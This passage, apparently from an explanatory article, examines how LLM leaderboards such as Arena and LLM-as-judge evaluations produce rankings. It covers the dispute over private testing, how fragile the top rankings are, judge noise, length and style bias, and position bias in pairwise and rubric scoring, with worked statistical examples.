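| 50 | 35 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues reported much larger effects from simulations. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, but the main text gives about 50 points for 20, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the result. LMArena's own simulation of identical submissions, described in the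 technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, found an effect about a tenth as large. LMArena estimated the inflation at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The rough formula gives 14 points for the same conditions, so Arena's figure is plausible. Twenty identical copies would produce a 50-point gain only if each had about 170 votes, but Arena required 2,000 votes before it listed a model. Arena therefore has the better case on how much luck alone can add to a score.

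Developers do not usually test identical copies, however. Suppose that 27 versions have true ratings that vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each receives 3,000 votes. The best score will then be about 42 points above the versions' average, with about 38 points from real differences and 4 from luck. LMArena argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. The calculation supports the first point, at least for well-tested models. But a developer with equally good candidates who could test only one would on average score about 42 points lower, so the competition can be unfair even when the scores are nearly accurate. The extra tests also favor versions that Arena's users like, which may not be better for other purposes.

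#### The test with real submissions

Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on Arena. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model made by Cohere, without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the intervals, each about 20 points either way, overlapped, so there was no evidence that the copies differed. That is correct, since a gap of 17 points is only about one standard error of the difference. But the experiment used identical copies to show that noise alone can move a model past several other models, and it did show this for models with wide intervals. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

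Arena's strongest reply is that votes cast after release are free of the selection effect, so the inflation shrinks as they accumulate. If the fit also keeps the votes from before release, the inflation fades only gradually. An 11-point inflation based on 3,000 votes would fall to 6.6 points after another 2,000 votes and to 2.5 after another 10,000. The announcement of a new model's rank may already have had its effect by then.

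#### Access, training data and retired models

The two sides also disagreed about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues called it an undisclosed policy for preferred companies. LMArena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. By April 2025, LMArena was advertising more than 300 pre-release evaluations in *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)*. Private testing was therefore not secret, but Singh and colleagues had to ask the organisers to learn that developers could test several versions at once. LMArena promised to state this explicitly.

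LMArena also disputed its critics' figure for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It accused the critics of reporting these models' share of the data as only 8.8% when the true share was 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from how the models were classified. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for models with open weights but more restrictive terms, a total of 38.6%.

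Data matter because developers can train on the prompts their models receive. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, while the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly between the two, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena pointed out that a language model, not people, had judged the Arena-Hard answers, so the result does not measure a gain on the live leaderboard. It is still reasonable evidence that training on Arena's prompts improves answers to similar prompts but not performance in general.

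The criticism about retired models received the least direct answer. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The team simulated four models on two kinds of task, gradually shifting from one kind to the other, and found that retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The simulated models differed sharply between tasks (one beat another 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second), so the result shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not that it has distorted Arena's by much. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly.

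Both sides had a commercial interest in the dispute. The lead researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks, and in October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

Since a reform in September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. It did not adopt the critics' central proposal, to publish every private score permanently. Arena still tests unreleased models under codenames and lists only those their developers choose to release, so developers can still pick the best of many versions.

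### How few votes decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top-ranked model. Testing every subset of votes would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and repeated the Bradley–Terry fit exactly. Any change they report is therefore certain, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the top-ranked model.

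Deleting just two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both deleted votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such losses are the most influential because the stronger model's expected score is close to 1 and its actual score is 0.

| Data | Votes or games deleted | Total | Share |
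|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Arena, language model as judge | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena for images | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Arena for web development | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena for search | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, language model as judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

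The result is good evidence against announcing a winner on the basis of a tiny lead, but weak evidence that the ratings themselves are far off. If the second model had 5,000 comparisons, each of those surprising losses would have lowered its rating by roughly 0.2 points, so the two leaders must have been less than a point apart. When two ratings are that close, any small change can reverse their order. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings were more fragile where the ratings were closer. Professional basketball rankings show the same fragility, even though the results of the games are not in doubt. Deleting the votes that most affect the ranking is also very different from losing a few at random.

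Confidence intervals help, but they do not remove the problem. Huang and colleagues repeated their test on rankings that used Arena's intervals, and in some cases a model still lost its position as sole leader after they deleted a small number of votes.

MT-bench, the most robust dataset, consists of 80 carefully written questions, with answers judged by experts. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and better judges explain its robustness. That may be right, but MT-bench also covers only six models, with larger differences in ability among them. When models differ more in ability, more votes must be deleted to change their ranking, regardless of who judges.

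People can also distort the ratings deliberately. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which a few hundred votes added to a site with 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings. In another, attackers could tell which model had written an anonymous answer, which would let them vote for or against it systematically. In a third, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Arena's filter for abnormal voting patterns is meant to catch arbitrary votes like these.

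To make the rankings more robust, Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are and using prompts that separate models better. In November 2025, Arena acted on the second idea by introducing a leaderboard restricted to expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. Arena reports that this leaderboard separates models more sharply. But the smaller sample makes the confidence intervals about four times as wide, so the expert leaderboard distinguishes models better than the full one only if the gaps between them are more than about four times as large.

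## Using a language model as the judge

Human votes are slow to collect, and experts' votes are expensive. An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to compare or score other models' answers, can make thousands of judgments in an hour. Testing one model on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of 805 instructions, costs under $10 and takes under three minutes, according to its developers. A precise rating on Arena requires waiting for visitors to cast thousands of votes.

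Expert judgments take far longer to collect than a language model's. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers rate research proposals alone, discuss them in pairs and then revise their ratings. The schedule adds up to about 90 hours of researchers' time, and only 92 pairs of proposals passed the filters for clear and confident preferences. A language model can judge 92 pairs in minutes, but its agreement with experts depends heavily on the task.

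### One judged comparison

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure AlpacaEval uses. The judge's prompt contains the original instruction, the two answers under short labels, and a request to name the answer that follows the instruction better. Like any language model, the judge assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software can either record just the label the judge produces, which gives a win or a loss, or take the probabilities of the two labels and rescale them to add up to 1.

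Suppose the judge gives label A a probability of 72%, label B 18%, and everything else 10%. The rescaled preference for the model labeled A is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80. Verdicts often depend on the order of the answers, so Xu's team ran each comparison in both orders. If the preference for that model is 0.60 after the swap, its score on this prompt is the average, 0.70. Its win rate is the average of these scores over all prompts, and a win rate of 70% corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(0.70/0.30) ≈ 147 rating points. With more than two models, the Bradley–Terry fit uses the fractional scores instead of whole wins.

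A judge's labels and its probabilities can lead to very different ratings. If the judge's preference for A is 0.60 on every prompt, averaging the probabilities gives A a 60% win rate and a 70-point lead. If the judge always outputs its most probable label instead, A wins every time and has no finite rating. Xu and colleagues report that fractional scores gave more accurate estimates than whole wins.

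Some prompts let the judge declare a tie, which usually counts as half a win. Others force a choice, even when the judge may have little reason to prefer either answer. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each, and also score every answer separately on a 10-point scale. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet on many questions the judge picked the same winner almost every time. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices overstate differences in quality. The scale may instead have been too coarse. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and a side-by-side comparison might reveal differences that don't show up in such scores.

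The wording of the judge's prompt also affects the verdict. When Yagubyan rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases. A win rate therefore depends on both the judge and the prompt.

### Three ways to arrange the comparisons

In a fixed-baseline evaluation, the judge compares every model with one reference model. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as the reference, and the original Arena-Hard used an early version of GPT-4. In a round robin, the judge compares every model with every other. The judge can also score each answer separately, and software then converts the scores into pairwise results by counting the higher score as a win.

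The table gives the number of judge calls for m models and n prompts, with the baseline counted among the m models.

| Design | Judge calls | 20 models, 805 prompts | Adding a 21st model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | n(m − 1) | 15,295 | 805 |
| Round robin | n × m(m − 1)/2 | 152,950 | 16,100 |
| Absolute scores | n × m | 16,100 | 805 |

Running each comparison in both orders doubles the number of judgments for the fixed baseline and the round robin. It doesn't affect absolute scoring, where the judge sees only one answer at a time.

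Using a fixed baseline requires few comparisons, but it loses precision when a model is much stronger or weaker than the baseline. With 805 independent win-or-loss verdicts, the standard error of a model's lead over the baseline is 12 rating points at a 50% win rate, 28 points at 95% and 62 points at 99%. An old baseline therefore becomes poor at distinguishing the best models as models improve. The ranking can also change with the choice of baseline if the judge's preferences are inconsistent across opponents.

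Round robins avoid the dependence on one opponent, but they need about ten times as many comparisons in this example. Xu and colleagues tested both designs on 20 models and compared the rankings with Arena's. The Kendall correlation, which is based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, rose from 82.1% to 86.3% with the round robin. This means that the number of pairs in the opposite order to Arena's fell from 17 to 13 out of 190, a modest gain for the extra comparisons. Xu and colleagues also proposed a tournament that places a new model by comparing it with opponents near its estimated level. On a leaderboard of 20 models, it needs five opponents instead of 19, and its results were nearly identical to the round robin's.

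Scoring each answer separately takes few calls and lets every pair of answers be compared, but judges tend to give many answers the same score. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) examined the scores that GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, gave to 480 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, 61% of the scores were exactly 0.85. The full set of scores correlated at only 0.39 with reference scores from GPT-5, a much stronger model. When GPT-4.1-nano gave two answers different scores, the one it scored higher also had the higher reference score 73.6% of the time. Counting ties as half correct lowers this figure to 64.1%.

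Most of those pairs compared answers to different prompts. Sood also checked 49 pairs in which both answers were to the same prompt. The judge tied 23 of them and was right on 22 of the other 26, or 85%. This supports his view that a judge is better at comparing than at measuring, but 18 of the 22 correct verdicts involved answers by a deliberately unhelpful model. On the remaining eight untied pairs, the judge was right four times, no better than guessing.

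### How often judges agree with people

Zheng and colleagues, the group that started Arena, ran the first large comparison between LLM judges and people in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight subjects, from writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 experts, mostly graduate students, gave about 3,000 verdicts on pairs of answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties as a third possible verdict, the figures were 66% and 63%, and random guessing would score 33%.

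A judge can agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other. If each expert departs at random from a shared preference 10.5% of the time, two experts will agree 81% of the time. A judge that departs at random from the same preference only 5.5% of the time will agree with an expert 85% of the time. Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. On MT-Bench, it ranged from about 70% for the most closely matched models to nearly 100% for the least closely matched. The reported agreement rate therefore depends partly on which models Zheng's team included.

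Later judges are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, but people now ask them to judge harder work. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, consists of professional tasks such as writing reports and building spreadsheets. The company reported that its automatic grader agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 71%. Many recent reliability figures measure agreement only between models. The 76% agreement in Yagubyan's study is between two judges from the same company, and Sood's 73.6% is between a small model and a larger one. Two models can agree because they share a mistake, so these figures do not show how well either one predicts human preferences.

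#### A hard case: research proposals

*TASTE* tests judges on a task where experts often disagree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. Before discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among preferences held with strong confidence after a discussion. Baig's team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the label 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs.

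Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from chance even for a single model. If 19 judges guessed at random, we would expect the best to score about 60% too. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just lucky. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as the researchers let it reason for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. But both results use the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent.

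All the other models in the test, including several released after Fable 5, scored within two standard errors of chance.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the errors to the question each proposal was meant to answer. They told the judges, as they had told the researchers, not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The judges' explanations suggest that they relied on this anyway in 42% of comparisons between proposals for the same question. Removing the question from the judge's prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but the test covered only 18 pairs, so the gain was about three verdicts.

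A commenter on the forum LessWrong fairly objected that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and could not search the web. The labels also record what researchers thought of each proposal, and nobody carried out the research to see which proposals were right.

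A model can do well at research when it is scored on results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and a limited computing budget, and measured how well they designed experiments and drew conclusions from them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This result does not show that the model could match experts' opinions of proposals, which is a different skill.

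### Tournaments between single outputs

A tournament can rate single texts, such as essays, plans or hypotheses, instead of models. A text does not change, so it fits the assumption of constant strength better than most chess players do.

Google's AI co-scientist, a system of cooperating language models introduced in February 2025, ranks its own research hypotheses this way. Every new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. The system compares leading hypotheses through simulated debates over several turns and weaker ones through a single judgment, updating their ratings after each verdict. Comparing every pair among 100 hypotheses would take 4,950 debates, so the system prioritizes new hypotheses, highly rated ones and similar pairs.

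Google used rising ratings as evidence that more computing time produced better hypotheses. That evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a steady supply of weak newcomers can raise the ratings of the top hypotheses without improving them. With a K-factor of 32, for example, a hypothesis rated 1400 gains 7.7 points by beating a newcomer rated 1200, even if the newcomer is worthless.

A better test compares the ratings with something outside the tournament. When Google applied the method to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. Research hypotheses rarely have an answer key, so *TastyBench* used later citations as a substitute. Language models compared summaries of papers in pairs. This produced complete rankings, as random guessing would have, but they were poor predictors of how quickly each paper gathered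 citations. The project's developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of quality, which may partly explain the result.

### A current leaderboard with LLM judges

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses only LLM judges for its GDPval-AA leaderboard. Models work on 220 of the GDPval tasks, from 44 occupations. They have tools for running code and searching the web, and they submit files such as documents and spreadsheets. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the software draws one judge for each comparison from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The judge receives the task, its reference files and two anonymous submissions in random order. An earlier version had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

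Each model's first comparisons use a balanced mix of tasks, judges and opponents. After that, the software mostly pairs models with similar ratings. A comparison between equal models provides about three times as much information about the gap between them as one between models 400 points apart, because the second outcome is largely predictable.

The methodology page gives two accounts of the final step. One describes a plain Bradley–Terry fit with ties as half-wins, and the other, in the notes on the current version 2.1, describes a fit called Crowd-BT. The plain version is probably a leftover from the previous release. Crowd-BT assumes that a judge sometimes reports the opposite of the better answer:

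P(verdict for A) = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Here p is the Bradley–Terry probability that A's submission is better, and q is the judge's reliability. If A wins 80% of verdicts, a plain fit to that pair gives A a 241-point lead. With q at 0.9, p must be 0.875 to produce the same 80%, and the lead grows to 338 points. The correction can make sense, because random errors shrink the gaps between ratings. But a reader who applies the usual formula to a 338-point gap will get 87.5%, although the judges would choose A only 80% of the time. Artificial Analysis reports that the change moved the scores but largely preserved the order.

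Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* sets its scale by arbitrarily fixing DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at its highest reasoning setting, at 1600. In late November 2026, it listed Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, Muse Wonder Full second with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856. Their intervals were about ±26 points, too wide to tell which of the three is best. Gemini 4 Carbon, which led Arena that month, was 14th with 1733. The two leaderboards use different tasks as well as different judges, so this contrast alone cannot show whether people and language models disagree about the same work.

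Artificial Analysis also uses absolute scores in AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects. Judges check each submission against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. Software turns the results into artificial matches, then combines these with verdicts on analysis and presentation to produce a single Elo rating.

### Noise and bias

A judge's verdicts contain two kinds of error. Noise is random and favours neither model, while bias consistently pushes verdicts in one direction. Averaging over more comparisons reduces the effect of noise on a win rate but does not reduce bias.

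If two models are equally good but a judge's bias gives one of them a 53% win rate, that model appears to lead by 21 Elo points. After 100 comparisons, the 95% interval is about ±68 points, so the false lead is too small to distinguish from chance. After 10,000, the interval is about ±7 points, and the result looks like firm evidence that one model is better. This situation is common because verdicts are cheap enough for anyone to collect the number needed to make a small bias statistically significant.

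A judge's verdict on the same pair of answers can vary considerably between trials. Yagubyan's judges departed from their own majority verdict in 13.6% of trials on average. The rate differed widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge's rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. Setting the judge to choose its most probable output every time reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. The judges were small models comparing closely matched answers, so stronger judges may be more consistent on ordinary pairs. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers between trials, so some of the variation may come from order rather than chance.

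In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 trials matched the majority over 50 trials 95% of the time on average. Eleven trials are therefore reasonable when one particular verdict matters, such as when choosing between two hypotheses. For ranking models, it is better to use the same number of judge calls on more prompts. If two models are equal and the judge departs from its majority verdict 13.6% of the time on every prompt, 1,100 calls give a standard error of the win rate of 3.8 percentage points with 100 prompts judged 11 times each, but 1.5 points with 1,100 prompts judged once each. Repeats also show only what the judge usually prefers, which may differ from what people prefer.

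Correcting bias requires information from outside the judge, such as human verdicts. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines many LLM verdicts with a small number of human ones. The method first estimates each judge's ratings and the preferences that the judges share. In its simplest form, it then assumes that people's ratings are the judges' shared ratings scaled up or down, and uses the human verdicts only to estimate the amount of scaling.

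Estimating one number takes far fewer human verdicts than estimating a full set of ratings. With N models and n human comparisons, a fit to human verdicts alone has an expected excess error of about (N − 1)/(2n), measured by logistic loss. The simplified fit has an error of about 1/(2n), plus any error from its assumption. For 20 models and 500 human comparisons, these terms are 0.019 and 0.001, so the simplified fit is better if the assumption adds less than 0.018. With 5,000 human comparisons, it is better only if the assumption adds less than 0.0018. The method therefore lets the weight on the LLM verdicts vary. Cai and colleagues also collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, but a bias that all the judges share can't be detected without human verdicts for comparison.

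### Length and style

Judges often favour longer answers, and so do people. This bias is easier to study than most because length is simple to measure. AlpacaEval and Arena both handle it by adding length to the model behind the ratings:

log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + β × d

The s terms are the models' log-strengths, d measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and β is the effect of length, which the fit estimates along with the strengths. Setting d to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. Suppose A wins 60% of verdicts, so the log-odds are 0.41, and its answers are always longer by the same amount. If β × d is 0.30, the remaining log-odds are about 0.11, and A's length-controlled win rate is 52.6%.

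Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval in 2024. Its formula limits the length term, d, to between −1 and 1 so that extreme lengths don't dominate, and also accounts for the difficulty of each instruction. They tested it by telling one GPT-4 model to write more briefly or at greater length than usual. Without length control, the model's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on the requested length. With it, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. AlpacaEval's ranking of models also agreed more closely with Arena's, with the Spearman correlation between the two rising from 0.94 to 0.98.

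Arena introduced its own version, called style control, in August 2024 and later made it the default. It adds terms for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Length affected votes about eight times as strongly as any formatting feature. With this control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. People cast these votes, so replacing an LLM judge with people would not have removed the problem.

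The main objection to controlling for length is that longer answers can be better. A longer answer may include a necessary warning, a second example or a step that the shorter one omits, and a user may be right to prefer it. The fit captures only that longer answers tend to win, not why. If better models write longer answers because they have more useful things to include, the control removes part of their real advantage. A similar problem arises with prompts that call for detail, because the model that provides it will write an answer that is both longer and better.

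The experiment with instructions to answer briefly or at length is stronger evidence of bias, because the model stayed the same while its win rate moved by 41 percentage points. But the longer answers may have contained more information, so some of the preference for them may have been deserved. Agreement with Arena cannot show how much was deserved, because Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval with Arena's votes before Arena had any style control. The higher correlation shows that the LLM judge had favoured length more than people did, not that people favoured it by the right amount. AlpacaEval still publishes the raw win rates next to the controlled ones, so readers who want thorough answers can use the raw rates.

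## Judges that favour the first or second answer

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. An answer's position does not affect its quality, whereas a longer answer may deserve some of the preference it receives. People show position bias too. Arena found that its users favoured the answer on the left.

Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order cannot reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every time. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of all the judges, 0.992 out of 1, and was also among the most position-biased.

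### The swap test

To detect position bias, testers show the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. A judge that cannot declare a tie will pick the same answer both times (a consistent verdict), whichever answer came first both times, or whichever came second both times. Zheng and colleagues reported their judges' results this way in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and found that most favoured the first answer.

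The share of consistent verdicts does not measure bias on its own, because random errors also lower it. A judge that guesses at random is consistent on half of the pairs, picks the first answer in both orders on a quarter, and picks the second answer in both orders on a quarter. A judge that always picks the first answer is never consistent. Random errors produce both kinds of inconsistency equally often, so if one kind is clearly more common, that is evidence of bias. Shi and colleagues therefore used two measures, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes. Position consistency is how often the judge picks the same answer after a swap, and preference fairness is how far it favours one position.

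In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early swap test with GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges. On 80 questions, the judges compared Vicuna-13B's answers with those of two other models.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate, shown first | Vicuna's win rate, shown second | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
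| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second, even though the prompt told them not to let the order affect their judgment. With ChatGPT as the judge, a tester could have reported that Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 of the 80 questions or on only two, depending on the order the tester chose.

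The order of the answers strongly affected GPT-4's verdicts when its scores for the two were within one point out of ten, but the verdicts were fairly stable when the scores differed by at least three points. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) report in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that Shi and colleagues also found that the quality gap has a large effect on position bias and that a difference in length does not. Position bias is therefore most likely to distort leaderboard comparisons between models of similar strength, where accuracy matters most.

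### Position as an order term

White's advantage in chess suggests a way to model position bias. A constant, the order term b, raises the log-odds of whichever answer comes first:

log-odds that A wins, shown first = s_A − s_B + b

log-odds that A wins, shown second = s_A − s_B − b

The judge favours the first answer when b is positive and the second when b is negative. White's advantage in chess, about 50 rating points, corresponds to a b of 0.29. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluations based on comparisons use, at minimum, a Bradley–Terry model with such a term instead of average win rates.

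Suppose A is slightly better than B, with true log-odds of 0.5, which gives it an expected score of 0.622 and a lead of 87 points. The judge has an order term of 2.35, so A wins 94.5% of the time when it comes first (log-odds 2.85) and 13.6% when it comes second (log-odds −1.85). A tester would report A as 495 points ahead if it always came first, and 321 points behind if it always came second.

Averaging the two win rates gives 54.1%, so A now correctly comes out ahead, but by only 28 points. The judge decides most of its verdicts by position, which leaves the quality of the answers with less influence on the result. Averaging stops position from helping one model more than the other, but it does not restore the influence of quality.

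*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) derives a simple rule for closely matched answers. Let D be the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers, minus the probability that it picks the second. Averaging the two orders gives a measured gap of about 1 − D² times the true gap. In the example, D is 0.913 − 0.087 = 0.826, so the measured gap is about 32% of the true gap. In chess, D is only about 0.14 and the factor is 0.98, which is why alternating colours works so well.

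The rule also holds for real judges. Liu and colleagues estimated each judge's order term on 594 prompts. They used 198 other prompts to measure how strongly each judge's verdicts responded to quality, with and without that term in the model. For the 15 judges with usable estimates, the ratio between the two measurements averaged 1.03 times the predicted value (95% interval 0.98 to 1.08).

Larger gaps lose a smaller share of their size. With the judge in the example, a true lead of 400 points appears as 181 and a lead of 800 as 519. Each pair keeps its correct order, but with more than two models the gaps no longer add up. If A truly leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, the averaged results put A 181 points above B and B 181 above C, which implies that A leads C by 362. The direct comparison of A and C gives 519. Cai and colleagues proved that order-averaged results from a position-biased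 judge almost never fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly when three models have all been compared with each other.

### Three judges, three biases

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had three judges compare 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders, with ties allowed. Their statistical method, BayesJudge, estimates each judge's position bias and the quality of the answers together.

Its coefficient, β, is half the order term defined above, because the method adds β to the term for the first answer and subtracts it from the term for the second, moving the log-odds by 2β. Claude Haiku 4.5's coefficient of −2.35 therefore corresponds to an order term of −4.70, twice the size of the one in the example. The last column of the table below shows how averaging both orders would change a true lead of 87 points, ignoring ties.

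| Judge | Picked first twice | Picked second twice | β | Order term | 87-point lead after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.11 | −0.22 | 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.57 | −1.14 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 3 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders on 79% of all pairs. Its order term is more than 800 rating points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's is 38, which is less than White's advantage in chess.

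The counts provide a rough check on these estimates. Under the model, the number of pairs on which a judge picks the first answer twice should be about e^(2b) times the number on which it picks the second answer twice, however good the answers are. For GPT-4o-mini, half the logarithm of 27/273 is −1.16, very close to the fitted −1.14. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same calculation gives −3.3, compared with a fitted −4.70. But the −3.3 rests on a single pair in which the first summary won twice, so any value from about −2.5 to −5.2 is plausible. The bias is large anywhere in that range.

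A judge with a coefficient near zero can still give individual verdicts that depend on the order. Swapping the summaries changed DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on 142 of the 1,000 pairs, including changes to or from a tie. The changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so such a judge is fair to models on average.

#### A conflicting result for GPT-4o-mini

Yagubyan reported in June 2026 that GPT-4o-mini favours the first answer, whereas BayesJudge found that the same model favours the second. Yagubyan's test had only 29 questions. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was for the first answer on 21 of them (72%, p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini's was for the first answer on 17 (59%), which is consistent with chance.

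This result probably doesn't measure position. The paper calls A the first answer, although the order was random in each trial. If A refers to a particular answer, the 72% shows a preference for that answer, and GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers itself. Yagubyan acknowledges that this could explain part of the result. If A instead refers to whichever answer came first, the judge's median rate of changing its verdict, 4%, would mean that on a typical question it picked the same position in 96% of trials, no matter which answer was there. That would be a much stronger bias than the paper describes. The first reading is more plausible, and it makes the study weak evidence of position bias. BayesJudge's larger test, which presented every pair in both orders, is more informative, although it covers only summaries.

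### Position bias in scoring rubrics

A judge that scores one answer at a time may still have to choose from a list, because its prompt often includes a rubric describing what each score from 1 to 5 means. Xu, Hirasawa and their team tested whether the order of these descriptions affects the score.

Six openly available models scored texts from four datasets, choosing each score from a list of five. The list appeared in ten orders, which put every score in every position twice, so a judge without position bias would pick each position 20% of the time, whatever the quality of the texts. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was almost even.

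When a prompt asks for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points out of 5.

These effects can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers per prompt, once with scores averaged over the ten orders and once with scores from the usual order. The top answer differed on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Position bias probably explains only part of this, because close scores can change places for many reasons, and the top answer also changed on 21–38% of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, which hardly favoured any position.

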